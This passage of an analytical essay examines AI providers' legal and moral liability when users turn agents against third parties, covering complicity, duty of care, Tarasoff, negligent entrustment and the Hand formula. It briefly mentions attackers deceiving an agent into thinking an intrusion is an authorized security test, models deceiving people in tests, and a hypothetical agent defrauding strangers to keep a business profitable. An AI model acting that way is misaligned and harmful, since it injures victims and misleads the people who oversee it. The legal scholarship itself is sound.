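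A clinic that gains more than $20 a year from agents has no complaint on the ex ante view, but on the ex post view a modest gain does little to offset a $200,000 loss. Happe and colleagues also think attackers are benefiting more than defenders for now. In any case, the clinic gains only from agents being widely available, not from the provider's decision to keep a customer it knows has broken into computer systems.

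### Contributing to someone else's wrong

A provider can owe compensation without being at fault, so the arguments about risk do not show that it deserves blame. Showing that it does requires a theory of complicity, or of contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they make themselves. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses a common example, the firebombing of Dresden. Someone who took part and doesn't care what happened, because the death toll would have been the same anyway, is missing something morally important. The provider did not take part in a burglary in Kutz's sense, because it never intended to do its share of one. His principle applies better inside the company. If managers and engineers together decided to cut back on abuse monitoring,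 none of them could escape accountability for that decision by saying that the others would have gone ahead anyway.

Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin do not require a shared plan. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary causal contribution to another person's wrong. The contributor has to act voluntarily, and has to know about both the contribution and the wrong or be at fault for not knowing. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for blame:

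CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the contributor's blame. RF is responsibility, which combines voluntariness and knowledge. BF is how bad the main wrong is, CF is the size and closeness of the contribution, and SP is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula still shows that there is no blame without responsibility, because RF multiplies everything else. It also shows that a contributor who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame, because the first term does not include SP.

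| Factor | March break-in | May break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of its contribution | Knew that some users hack | Knew that this user had hacked this clinic |
| Knowledge of the wrong | User claimed to have permission | Clinic's complaint and the logs showed he had none |
| Centrality | Agent did nearly all the work, though another might have replaced it | Same |
| Proximity | Provider's servers ran the model until the last step | Same |
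| Reversibility | Could have stopped the session if it had noticed | Had weeks to close the account |
| Shared purpose | None | None |

The provider contributed as much to the March burglary as to the May one, but by May it knew the customer had used its agent for a burglary, and it had time to act. It chose to keep supplying the agent, so it shares the blame for the second burglary. The argument applies to the March burglary only if the provider's ignorance was its own fault, for example because it had turned off monitoring to save money. Knowing that some customers will be criminals gives a provider reason to look for them, but it is weak grounds for blaming the provider for each crime it misses.

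Jane Doe alleges that an OpenAI employee reviewed her stalker's account and restored it, which would closely resemble the April decision. Tumbler Ridge is different because OpenAI banned the shooter's first account. Its decision not to call the police was an omission, and would count as complicity only if it causally contributed to the shooting. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, use "acquiescence" for knowing about a problem and allowing it without contributing to it. They think acquiescence can still create a responsibility to act. The moral case for calling the police therefore depends mainly on a duty to prevent harm. Complicity better fits the allegations about what ChatGPT told the shooter.

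Stanbury and colleagues also argue that complicity counts against someone but does not settle whether they are to blame overall, which depends partly on how they respond. In April, the provider could have responded well by closing the account, telling the clinic what the agent had taken and saving the logs.

### The attacker's choice

The user decided to rob the clinic, so it is natural to think that he alone is responsible for the robbery. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its best-known form. They argued that when one person creates a situation and another freely and deliberately exploits it, the result is ordinarily the second person's doing, not the first's. The user did this, so on their account the provider did not cause the break-in.

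Blomberg's *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy) argues that a person who acts freely is not always the only one responsible for the act. In one example, Stringer corrupts Omar, who then kills Mouzone. Omar acts autonomously and is to blame. It may be wrong to say that Stringer "killed" Mouzone, but he is also to blame for the killing, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Unlike Stringer, the provider did not talk anyone into burglary. The example therefore shows that the user's free choice does not automatically clear the provider, but any case against the provider must still rest on what it knew and did.

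The objection is even weaker against a duty to prevent harm. A night guard who lets a burglar in cannot use the burglar's free choice as an excuse, because the guard's job is to stop people who make that choice. Hart and Honoré's principle does not determine whether a provider has a similar job.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

The provider might also say that the user would have robbed the clinic anyway, with a competitor's agent or an open-weight model. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* examines this defense in the arms trade. The argument is that a sale is permissible if it leaves the victims no worse off than they would have been without it. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said, "They could buy CS gas from the US."

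The defense deserves serious attention. MacAskill (2014) points out that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. The defense also has some factual support here, because DeepSeek's models were running attacks on online shops alongside Claude.

But sellers rarely know that their sale makes no difference. Christensen observes that buyers usually choose a supplier for a reason, and that a lower price leaves them with money to buy more weapons. Similarly, an agent that breaks in faster or more cheaply lets the user attack more clinics. Christensen adds that Britain has issued some export licenses with no limit on quantity, and a government that does not know how much it has allowed cannot claim to know that the sales changed nothing. Nor can a provider claim to know that its agent made no difference if it stops watching an account after a complaint.

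Sometimes the harm would have happened without the seller's product, and the question is then whether that excuses the seller. Christensen discusses Victor Tadros's case of a soldier who is about to kill a villager and offers Jim, a bystander, some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but Jim surely acts wrongly if he accepts. In May, the provider also profits from a harm that it says would have happened anyway. The cases differ in that Jim has to kill to get the jellybeans, while the provider would earn the same fee if the user only made spreadsheets. But Christensen suggests that a seller can exploit victims' vulnerability without intending them any harm.

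Christensen answers that victims suffer an extra harm when they see that a seller armed their attacker and seemed not to care what happened to them. This harm seems minor compared with the theft of medical records, and a clinic that never learns which agent attacked it does not suffer this harm.

The defense is most persuasive against a claim for compensation. If another agent would have taken the same records the same night, it is harder to explain why this provider owes the clinic for the whole loss. The law's but-for test raises the same difficulty. But if every provider could use this defense, the clinic would have no claim against any of them.

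### Too many hands

In the invented case, one company makes and runs the agent, but often one company trains the model, another builds the software around it and a third sells the product. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of reported AI incidents, found no responses in the cases where third parties had deployed a large technology company's language model, even though it was clear who was accountable. The incident database is not a representative sample, but the finding suggests that when several companies are involved, each may leave the response to the others.

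Happe and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that would prevent this. Under the proposal, everyone who causally contributed to an outcome is fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended, though good reasons can override the default. That ensures the clinic has someone to turn to, but it would be a harsh rule for assigning blame. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds an agent with the best safeguards available, and someone later replaces its model with a more capable one that gets past those safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen. The toolmaker still contributed to the harm but is much harder to blame for it.

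Their test is whether each party could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Suppose the clinic's attacker had used a deployer's product the week after the provider upgraded the model inside it. The deployer might have had no way to know what the new model could do. The provider would not have that excuse, because it could have tested the model before the upgrade.

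## When a provider owes care to strangers

A negligence suit can fail before anyone examines how careful the provider was. Judges decide whether a duty of care existed, often at the start of a case, while juries usually decide whether the defendant met it. If the judge finds no duty, the plaintiffs may never read the company's internal messages or question its staff. OpenAI has denied having a duty to warn in both the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge cases.

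### Creating a risk and failing to rescue

American judges often consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the common law written by the American Law Institute, which is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. A judge may make an exception for a whole class of cases but has to give a reason of principle or policy. Under section 37, someone who did not create the risk has no duty of care unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, so a swimmer may ordinarily ignore a drowning stranger.

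Under the commentary on section 7, the test is whether the defendant's conduct as a whole left the victim in more danger than if it had never happened. That danger can include another person's crime. The test does not neatly separate acts from omissions. A driver who forgets to brake has only failed to do something, but created the danger by driving. Under section 19, a defendant can also be careless by giving a third party a foreseeable opportunity to do wrong.

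When the defendant did not create the risk, the most important exception is in section 41. Someone who has a special relationship with a dangerous person must take reasonable care to protect others from that person. The section's examples are parents of dependent children, custodians such as prisons, some employers, and mental health professionals, and judges can add others.

The law's presumption therefore favors a victim who claims that a provider's agent helped the attacker, but is against one who claims that the provider failed to warn. British Columbia relies heavily on the failure to warn, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school accuse the company of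 a "conscious decision" not to alert the authorities.

In the *Elizabeth Mall complaint*, a bystander wounded in the Florida State shooting alleges that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack and talked with the gunman at length about school shootings, notoriety and the campus. Similarly, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a suit over an alleged murder plot in North Carolina claims that the chatbot wrote the wife a "personalized plan" for killing her husband and getting away with it.

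The same facts can support both claims. Suppose Van Rootselaar had never used ChatGPT again after OpenAI banned her in June 2025. By keeping quiet, the company would have left the people of Tumbler Ridge in the danger they already faced, and the plaintiffs would need an exception to section 37. But she came back, and the plaintiffs say ChatGPT then gave her advice about weapons. If it did, OpenAI's product added to the danger. Calling the police would then be one of several precautions a jury could find the company should have taken, and the plaintiffs would not need a separate duty to warn.

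OpenAI disputes the claim that it helped the gunman in the Florida State case. A spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet," as quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. If that is right, the gunman could have learned the same things from a search engine, and OpenAI can argue that it created no new risk. A lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rejects the comparison: "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" The argument from public information is much weaker for an agent that spends a day breaking into a company, because the attacker gets the agent's labor as well as its information.

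### Inviting a third party's wrong

California's best-known case about a business prompting others to act dangerously is Weirum v. RKO General (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control the teenagers. The California Supreme Court held that the station owed a duty of care, even without a special relationship with anyone involved, because its contest had created the danger.

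The station did not want reckless driving, just as OpenAI does not want shootings. But the court distinguished the contest from ordinary commercial invitations, such as a shop's announcement of a sale that might draw a crowd. Putting a capable agent on the market is probably more like announcing a sale. A chatbot that flatters a particular user and urges him on is closer to the contest, which may explain why Mall's complaint emphasizes ChatGPT's "sycophantic assistance" and alleges that it praised Van Rootselaar's ammunition device.

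### Supplying someone known to be dangerous

Section 390 of the older Restatement (Second) covers negligent entrustment. It makes a supplier liable for the resulting physical harm if the supplier knew or had reason to know that the recipient was likely to use the thing supplied in an unreasonably risky way. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend.

The rule applies to sales in some states. In Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997), a store sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he shot and paralyzed his former girlfriend with it. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could recover from the store, though she had never dealt with K-Mart. Her claim depended on this buyer's condition when the store sold him the rifle, so she did not have to show that selling rifles was careless in general.

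In the hypothetical clinic case, negligent entrustment fits the May break-in better than the March one. In March the provider knew only that some of its customers commit crimes, which every car dealer also knows. "Reason to know" covers facts the supplier already has, but does not require it to investigate each buyer. Jane Doe can argue that an automated flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" was such a fact, even if the employee who reviewed it drew the wrong conclusion. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs must also prove a link between what OpenAI knew about the banned account and the account Van Rootselaar opened afterward.

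The analogy is stronger for a provider that hosts its model. K-Mart lost control of the rifle when the buyer left the store, but a hosting provider supplies the model again with every request and can stop at any time. The doctrine hardly applies to an open-weight provider, which seldom knows who its users are.

There are two obstacles to applying Section 390. It refers to a "chattel," meaning a movable object, so a court would have to extend it to an online service. That seems a modest step, since the reason for the rule has little to do with whether the dangerous thing is a physical object. The rule's limit to physical harm is a more serious obstacle, because it would exclude the clinic's financial losses.

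### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request and let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

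The California Supreme Court ruled for the parents in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). It held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court thought the danger to life outweighed the university's objection that warnings would betray patients' confidences. The university also objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence, and the court answered by requiring only ordinary professional judgment.

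OpenAI's motion denying that it has a therapist's duty refers to a serious threat against a "readily identifiable person," as Bot Mutiny quotes it. That wording reflects how narrow the duty has become in California. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), a county released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill some young child in the neighborhood, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. The California Supreme Court found that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A California statute now confines therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

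Other states have different rules. Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to all foreseeable victims in Volk v. DeMeerleer (2016), while a Florida appeals court rejected Tarasoff altogether in 1991. On the public evidence, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have difficulty establishing a duty under California's rule, because descriptions of gun violence are not a threat against a particular pupil. Doe has a stronger case because she alleges that the man's chat logs named his targets. If they did, OpenAI could have identified the people he might hurt.

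Both would still have to persuade a judge that a chatbot company resembles a therapist. Users tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, sometimes over months. But a therapist has a limited number of patients and is trained to assess them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction or vent. A duty to assess all of them would push the company toward reading far more private conversations, and users afraid of being monitored might stop asking for help.

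The plaintiffs can propose a narrower duty that begins only when trained staff have reviewed a conversation and judged it dangerous. British Columbia's allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled their own reviewers would meet that condition. This limit answers much of the worry about scale. But a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers, so a judge who adopted it would probably have to treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

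### The Rowland factors

California judges weigh the factors from Rowland v. Christian (1968), which include how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the injury. They also weigh moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden of the duty on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. They apply these factors to a category of cases, such as break-ins carried out with hosted agents, and leave the details of a particular break-in to the jury.

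Several of the factors favor victims of hosted agents. Providers' reports on misuse help show that misuse is foreseeable, and an agent that carries out most of an attack is closely connected to the injury. On moral blame, plaintiffs in the 30 Tumbler Ridge complaints filed in September 2026 accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The burden is harder to assess because stricter monitoring would also catch legitimate security testers.

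But the Rowland factors cannot create a duty to protect where none exists. In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), three young athletes sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee over sexual abuse by their coach. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must first show that the defendant created the risk or had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. If the plaintiff shows this, courts then use the Rowland factors to decide whether to limit or remove the duty.

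The athletes' claim against the governing body survived because the governing body could control which coaches took part. Their claim against the Olympic Committee failed because the committee had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes. Providers that sell through deployers may argue that they are in the committee's position. That argument would be weak for a provider that can see and block the deployer's individual users, and stronger for one that sees only anonymous requests.

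A plaintiff who passes the first step can still lose at the second. In Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023), the same court accepted that an employer's carelessness about COVID-19 could foreseeably lead to infections in its workers' families, but refused to recognize a duty to them, largely because so many claims were possible. Providers will cite that case whenever one hacking campaign has hundreds of thousands of victims.

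### After the victim has complained

A stranger's complaint changes the facts on which other duties depend, though it does not automatically create a duty itself. Once Doe had identified herself and the man she feared, OpenAI could no longer claim not to know who was in danger, and any further service to him began to look like entrustment. St. Clair can argue that her objections to Grok's images gave xAI notice too.

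The provider's reply may matter as much as the complaint. Under section 42 of the Restatement (Third), someone who undertakes to protect another person must do so with reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if the person relies on the help. A victim who hears that the company is dealing with her stalker may rely on that and put off going to the police. Doe says she received an acknowledgment from OpenAI. It expresses concern but is not obviously a promise, so whether OpenAI undertook to protect her could depend on the rest of the correspondence.

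A victim has a stronger claim when the provider has explicitly promised to help. Cecilia Barnes complained to Yahoo that her former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs, and an executive assured her that the company would take care of it. She alleged that Yahoo then did nothing for about two months. In Barnes v. Yahoo! (2009), a federal appeals court let her pursue a claim based on the promise, although a federal immunity law for online platforms blocked her negligence claim. The decision gives companies a reason to answer complaints vaguely.

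Complaints can be false. A stalker might report his victim's account to have it shut down, and a hacker might report a security firm. A sensible duty would therefore require the provider to investigate credible complaints promptly and act on what it finds.

### The argument that ordinary sales create no duty

Almost any useful product helps some criminals, and judges do not want juries deciding case by case whether a shop should have sold an ordinary product such as a kitchen knife. Comment h to section 19 acknowledges this reluctance. The concern applies with some force to general-purpose agents, because a jury that has just heard about a terrible crime will hear little about the people who use the same agent to repair software.

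Hamilton v. Beretta (2001) illustrates this reluctance. Relatives of people killed with handguns, and one man who had survived a shooting, sued gun manufacturers, arguing that the companies fed the illegal market in New York by oversupplying dealers in states with weak gun laws. A federal jury found three manufacturers liable to the survivor, though nobody had recovered the gun that wounded him. The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers had owed the victims any duty, and it answered that they had not.

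The New York judges gave reasons that an AI provider could also use. The class of possible plaintiffs was enormous, and a gun typically passed through a wholesaler, a retailer and often several later owners or a thief before anyone fired it. The manufacturers had no control over the people who misused their guns, and the plaintiffs had not shown that different marketing would have kept guns from those people. Congress has since given gun makers immunity, so courts have had fewer chances to reconsider.

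An open-weight provider resembles those manufacturers fairly closely, but a hosted provider deals directly with the attacker, keeps records of his requests, and can cut him off during the crime. The New York court said that a duty can arise when a defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer puts it in the best position to prevent the harm. It also left room for a claim against a manufacturer that knew particular dealers were supplying criminals. Victims who can point to one account and what the provider knew about it should therefore do better than those who object to the sale of agents in general. News From The States quotes Bakari Sellers, a lawyer for the family of a man killed at Florida State, on "the duty owed to the American public." Under Hamilton, a narrower description of that duty may be safer in court.

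OpenAI argues that it could not have known the Florida State gunman's plan. His victims reply that his requests made sense only when read together. CyberScoop quotes their claim that the information he sought, taken cumulatively, showed "reason for concern that Ikner had a plan to cause harm." PBS reports the allegation that he asked when the student union was busiest. The pattern is easy to see after the shooting, but neither side has yet made public the evidence needed to determine whether software could have picked it out beforehand, among all the students asking when a building is busy.

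Florida law may not require the plaintiffs to win that argument at the duty stage. In McCain v. Florida Power (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a duty arises when conduct creates a general and foreseeable "zone of risk." Whether the particular injury was foreseeable is a question of causation. The Restatement (Third) moves foreseeability from duty to breach. On either approach, OpenAI's ignorance of this gunman's plan would give a jury reason to find that the company acted reasonably or did not cause the deaths, but it would be a poor reason for a judge to hold that the company owed no duty of care. OpenAI has a stronger defense against the separate claim that it failed to warn, because its own conduct must have created the zone of risk.

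### What courts have ruled

No court appears to have decided whether a provider owes a duty to a stranger whom a user attacks. The closest ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando held that the defendants owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026).

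That decision came at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes the allegations are true, and it does not bind other judges. The victim was also a user. Zone-of-risk reasoning could extend to strangers, since a company that makes a user violent endangers the people around him, but Conway did not have to consider an intervening crime. Appeals that might resolve the question are slow to come because cases end early. In a similar suit in Colorado, the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle.

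In an early ruling on duty, a judge dismissed a negligence claim against OpenAI by authors who objected to the use of their books as training data, because they had not alleged that OpenAI had a legal duty to safeguard their works (Loeb & Loeb, *Tremblay v. OpenAI Inc*, 2024). The ruling is of little use in cases about violence, because the copying put nobody's body or property at risk.

### Why the forum matters

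*OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports that OpenAI's motion to move the suits lists police officers, mental health providers and school officials in British Columbia whom a California court cannot compel to testify. The company will want their testimony to show that others had their own chances to prevent the attack. But when Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario, it argued that a company based in the United States should not have to litigate there. The court disagreed, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Media vs OpenAI*. Plaintiffs can quote one position against the other, though the two are not strictly inconsistent, since the Ontario case concerned copying and not a shooting.

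The location of the trial does not automatically decide which law applies. A court in British Columbia would normally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and lawyers could argue about whether that was the school or OpenAI's offices. A California court would compare the two governments' interests and might choose Canadian law on some issues.

Canadian judges decide whether to recognize a new duty of care with the Anns/Cooper test, named after an English case and Cooper v. Hobart (2001). The plaintiff must show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the parties' relationship was close enough to make a duty fair ("proximity"). If both are present, the judge considers whether wider policy reasons count against a duty. Because foreseeability is part of duty itself in Canada, OpenAI's claim that it could not have known would be more useful there.

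Rankin's Garage v. J.J. (2018) shows how demanding the first stage can be. Two teenagers in a small Ontario town had been drinking and smoking marijuana when they found an unlocked car with its keys inside at a garage. The 16-year-old drove without a license and crashed, and his 15-year-old passenger suffered a catastrophic brain injury. A jury put 37% of the responsibility on the garage. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed, seven to two. It accepted that the garage could have foreseen a theft, but found too little evidence that the garage should have foreseen a thief driving dangerously and hurting someone.

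The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs seem to have better evidence on that point than the passenger did. The June 2025 conversations were about shooting people, so OpenAI had warning of the kind of harm that followed. Proximity may be harder to establish. In Childs v. Desormeaux (2006), the same court held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to people whom a drunk guest later injured on the road. It distinguished the hosts from bars, which profit from serving alcohol, can monitor their customers, and do owe a duty to other road users. A provider that charges for an agent and monitors how people use it looks more like a bar than a party host. A judge could still distinguish the provider from a bar, whose customers are easier to monitor because they are in one room.

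A transfer to Canada could also shrink the families' claims, even if a Canadian judge recognized the duty. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, and American juries can award far more than the cap, even though it has risen with inflation. British Columbia's wrongful death law has long given bereaved parents nothing for grief. Survivors with psychological injuries might fare better, because the court held in Saadati v. Moorhead (2017) that they can recover damages without a diagnosed psychiatric illness.

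### Financial and emotional harm

Most of the duties described so far protect people from bodily injury and property damage. Fraud and data theft usually cause neither. Ramakrishnan illustrates the gap with Ultramares v. Touche (1931), in which accountants carelessly audited a company and a lender that relied on their figures lost its money. The lender could not recover in negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. The same limit applies to careless physical acts. In Robins Dry Dock v. Flint (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and a company that had chartered the ship could not sue for the weeks it lost use of the ship.

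Judges keep this rule because financial losses spread without any clear limit. In 2019, the California Supreme Court cited this reason when it denied compensation to local businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The rule doesn't cover financial losses that follow from an injury or damaged property. A hospital could claim the income it lost because an attacker wrecked its machines, but the clinic in the invented case lost only money and secrets.

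Some courts have relaxed the rule for stolen data. In Dittman v. UPMC (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer had a duty to protect the personal details it had collected from its workers, even though their losses were only financial. That ruling helps people sue the organization that held their records, but it helps less against an AI provider, which neither asked for the records nor stored them.

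Negligence law similarly limits claims for emotional harm. It generally compensates only people who were themselves in physical danger or who saw a close relative killed or badly hurt, along with people in a few special relationships, such as a bereaved family's with its undertaker. Pupils who hid from the Tumbler Ridge gunfire may qualify, but a woman humiliated by a sexualized image of herself probably does not. Doe's claim for fear and a damaged reputation would have to rest partly on other torts or on the threats of violence.

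Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes." In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. Under the existing rule on financial loss, the agent's careless developer would be in much the same position as a trader whose escaped parrot says plausible things about the stock market. The trader would owe nothing to someone who bought shares on the parrot's advice. Most people would see a great difference between the two cases.

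Ramakrishnan argues that courts should require developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that behave in ways that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same. The intentional torts and criminal law would define the harms developers had to guard against, but developers would still be liable only for carelessness. He thinks a general duty to avoid causing financial or emotional harm would be far too broad, because developers might have to compensate users who grieve when a favorite model is withdrawn. Even a duty not to enable fraud would go too far in his view, because it would expose a programming teacher to a suit whenever a former pupil became a fraudster.

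He gives several reasons for this. Leading developers promised governments, including the United States government, that they would guard against such behavior, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. Courts have created torts before when the law fell behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong, as they did for invasions of privacy. They have also been more willing to protect people from financial loss when one side depends heavily on the other's care. The developer also made the agent and its tendencies, so it is more closely connected to the wrong than the teacher is to the pupil's fraud.

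His best authority is Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners (2023). New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for careless supervision, even though their losses were purely financial, because the bank knew or should have known of warning signs in the banker's past behavior. The precedent is stronger against a provider that had already seen its model deceive people in tests than against one facing an entirely new kind of misconduct.

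The proposal works better for agents that go wrong on their own than for agents that follow a criminal's instructions. An agent that knowingly steals card numbers for its user is still doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. But attackers often trick an agent into believing it is carrying out an authorized security test, as the espionage group did with Claude. A human employee deceived this way might lack the intent the crime requires. The duty would therefore not apply in one of the most common kinds of attack unless courts judged the agent by what it should have suspected.

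Borrowing from hacking law raises another difficulty. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to help a company that spends heavily on investigating an agent's intrusions even though its systems weren't damaged. The act lets some victims sue the hacker, but Congress barred suits under that provision for negligent software design. State judges could still recognize a duty, but a provider would question their using the act to create the kind of claim that Congress excluded from it.

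## Reasonable care and proof of causation

Even if a judge recognizes a duty of care, the victim must prove that the provider was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Juries usually decide both points. A provider found careless can still owe nothing, because the attacker might have done the same damage with another company's model.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm

In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The attendant had left 21 hours earlier without a good excuse. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave a formula for deciding whether the owner should have kept someone there. Let P be the probability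 of an accident, L the loss it would cause and B the burden of the precaution. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Whether it is negligent to leave a barge unattended depends on the circumstances. The barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbor, but an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours on a busy wartime waterfront.

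Suppose attackers use a provider's agent for 40 intrusions a year, and each costs the victim $2 million. Checking every customer's identity would cost the provider $20 million a year and prevent 30% of the intrusions. This would prevent 12 intrusions and $24 million in losses, so a reasonable provider would run the check. But the check would also drive away some honest customers who can't or won't hand over identity documents. If they lose $10 million worth of useful work a year, the burden of the check (B) rises to $30 million, and the provider may reasonably omit it.

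The victim's lawyer could then propose that the provider check only customers whose agents probe other people's networks. Suppose this would cost $6 million, lose $2 million of legitimate use and prevent ten intrusions, saving $20 million. The provider should clearly do it. Extending the check to everyone else would cost another $22 million and prevent only two more intrusions.

Plaintiffs therefore need to name a specific precaution and show that it was worth its cost. In McCarty v. Pheasant Run (1987), an intruder entered a hotel room through an unlocked sliding door and attacked the guest. Judge Richard Posner applied Hand's formula and refused to hold the hotel liable because the guest had not proved that any cost-effective measure would have stopped the attack. *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc* (2020), a book chapter, includes an imagined dissent in which Hannah Brenner Johnson objects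 that courts using the formula often undervalue what a victim of sexual violence loses. A jury asked to put a dollar value on months of stalking would face the same difficulty.

### What counts as a burden

The $10 million of lost use determined the outcome of the example, so both sides would dispute it. Ramakrishnan thinks such losses should count. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In a negligence case, the jury can weigh the theft against the value of the lessons to other people.

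That argument justifies counting what honest users lose, but the provider's lost sales are a poor measure of that loss. A customer who refuses the identity check and buys a similar agent from a competitor has lost very little. A security tester who waits a day for approval has lost a day's work, not the whole value of the agent. A court should look for evidence of how many people would go without an agent altogether.

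A provider could also dispute the other side of the formula. If $1.5 million of each $2 million loss is stolen money and $500,000 is damaged equipment, the provider could argue that the stolen money should not count, because negligence law rarely compensates financial loss. The universal check would then save only $6 million.

Some scholars reject this kind of balancing when people may be hurt. Gregory Keating argues that preventing physical harm deserves priority because such harm destroys people's ability to run their own lives. He also argues that precautions should go as far as is reasonably possible, even when their burdens exceed their benefits. On that view, $10 million of inconvenience spread over many customers would be a weak reason to tolerate shootings.

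Courts may be closer to Keating than the textbooks suggest. Wright finds in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that judges seldom mention the formula and almost never decide cases by it. Hand mentioned it in only 11 opinions during five decades on the federal bench, and according to Wright he never applied it. Wright thinks judges rely on ideas of justice that reflect the parties' rights and their relationships with each other. The formula is still useful for organizing the evidence, but a jury may not rule for whichever side has the larger number.

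A victim may allege that the provider was careless to release the model at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in Lance v. Wyeth (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan cites the case to show that negligence law covers more than missing safeguards. The argument matters most for open-weight models, which the provider cannot recall.

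### Evidence of what a reasonable provider does

Juries rarely get figures this exact, so they look at what other companies do. Following common practice helps a defendant but is not a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs did not have one. A radio would have cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. Likewise, a provider could not excuse weak monitoring by showing that its competitors' monitoring was just as weak.

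Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers more leniently, by the customs of their profession. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, suggests that this standard might suit AI developers, because methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are best. Developers would have to testify about what the industry does, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. But a patient can choose a doctor, while third-party victims have no say in the customs set by a few competing companies, so the ordinary standard of reasonable care seems better for them. Even under that standard, Choi notes, a developer would not have to adopt the newest research before it was well established.

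Voluntary standards can also serve as evidence. Kierans and colleagues argue that the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore already has potential legal force. Choi is more doubtful, because the framework lists broad values such as safety and fairness but leaves the thresholds to "human judgment." A plaintiff can more easily prove that a company broke a specific rule, such as a deadline for reviewing complaints.

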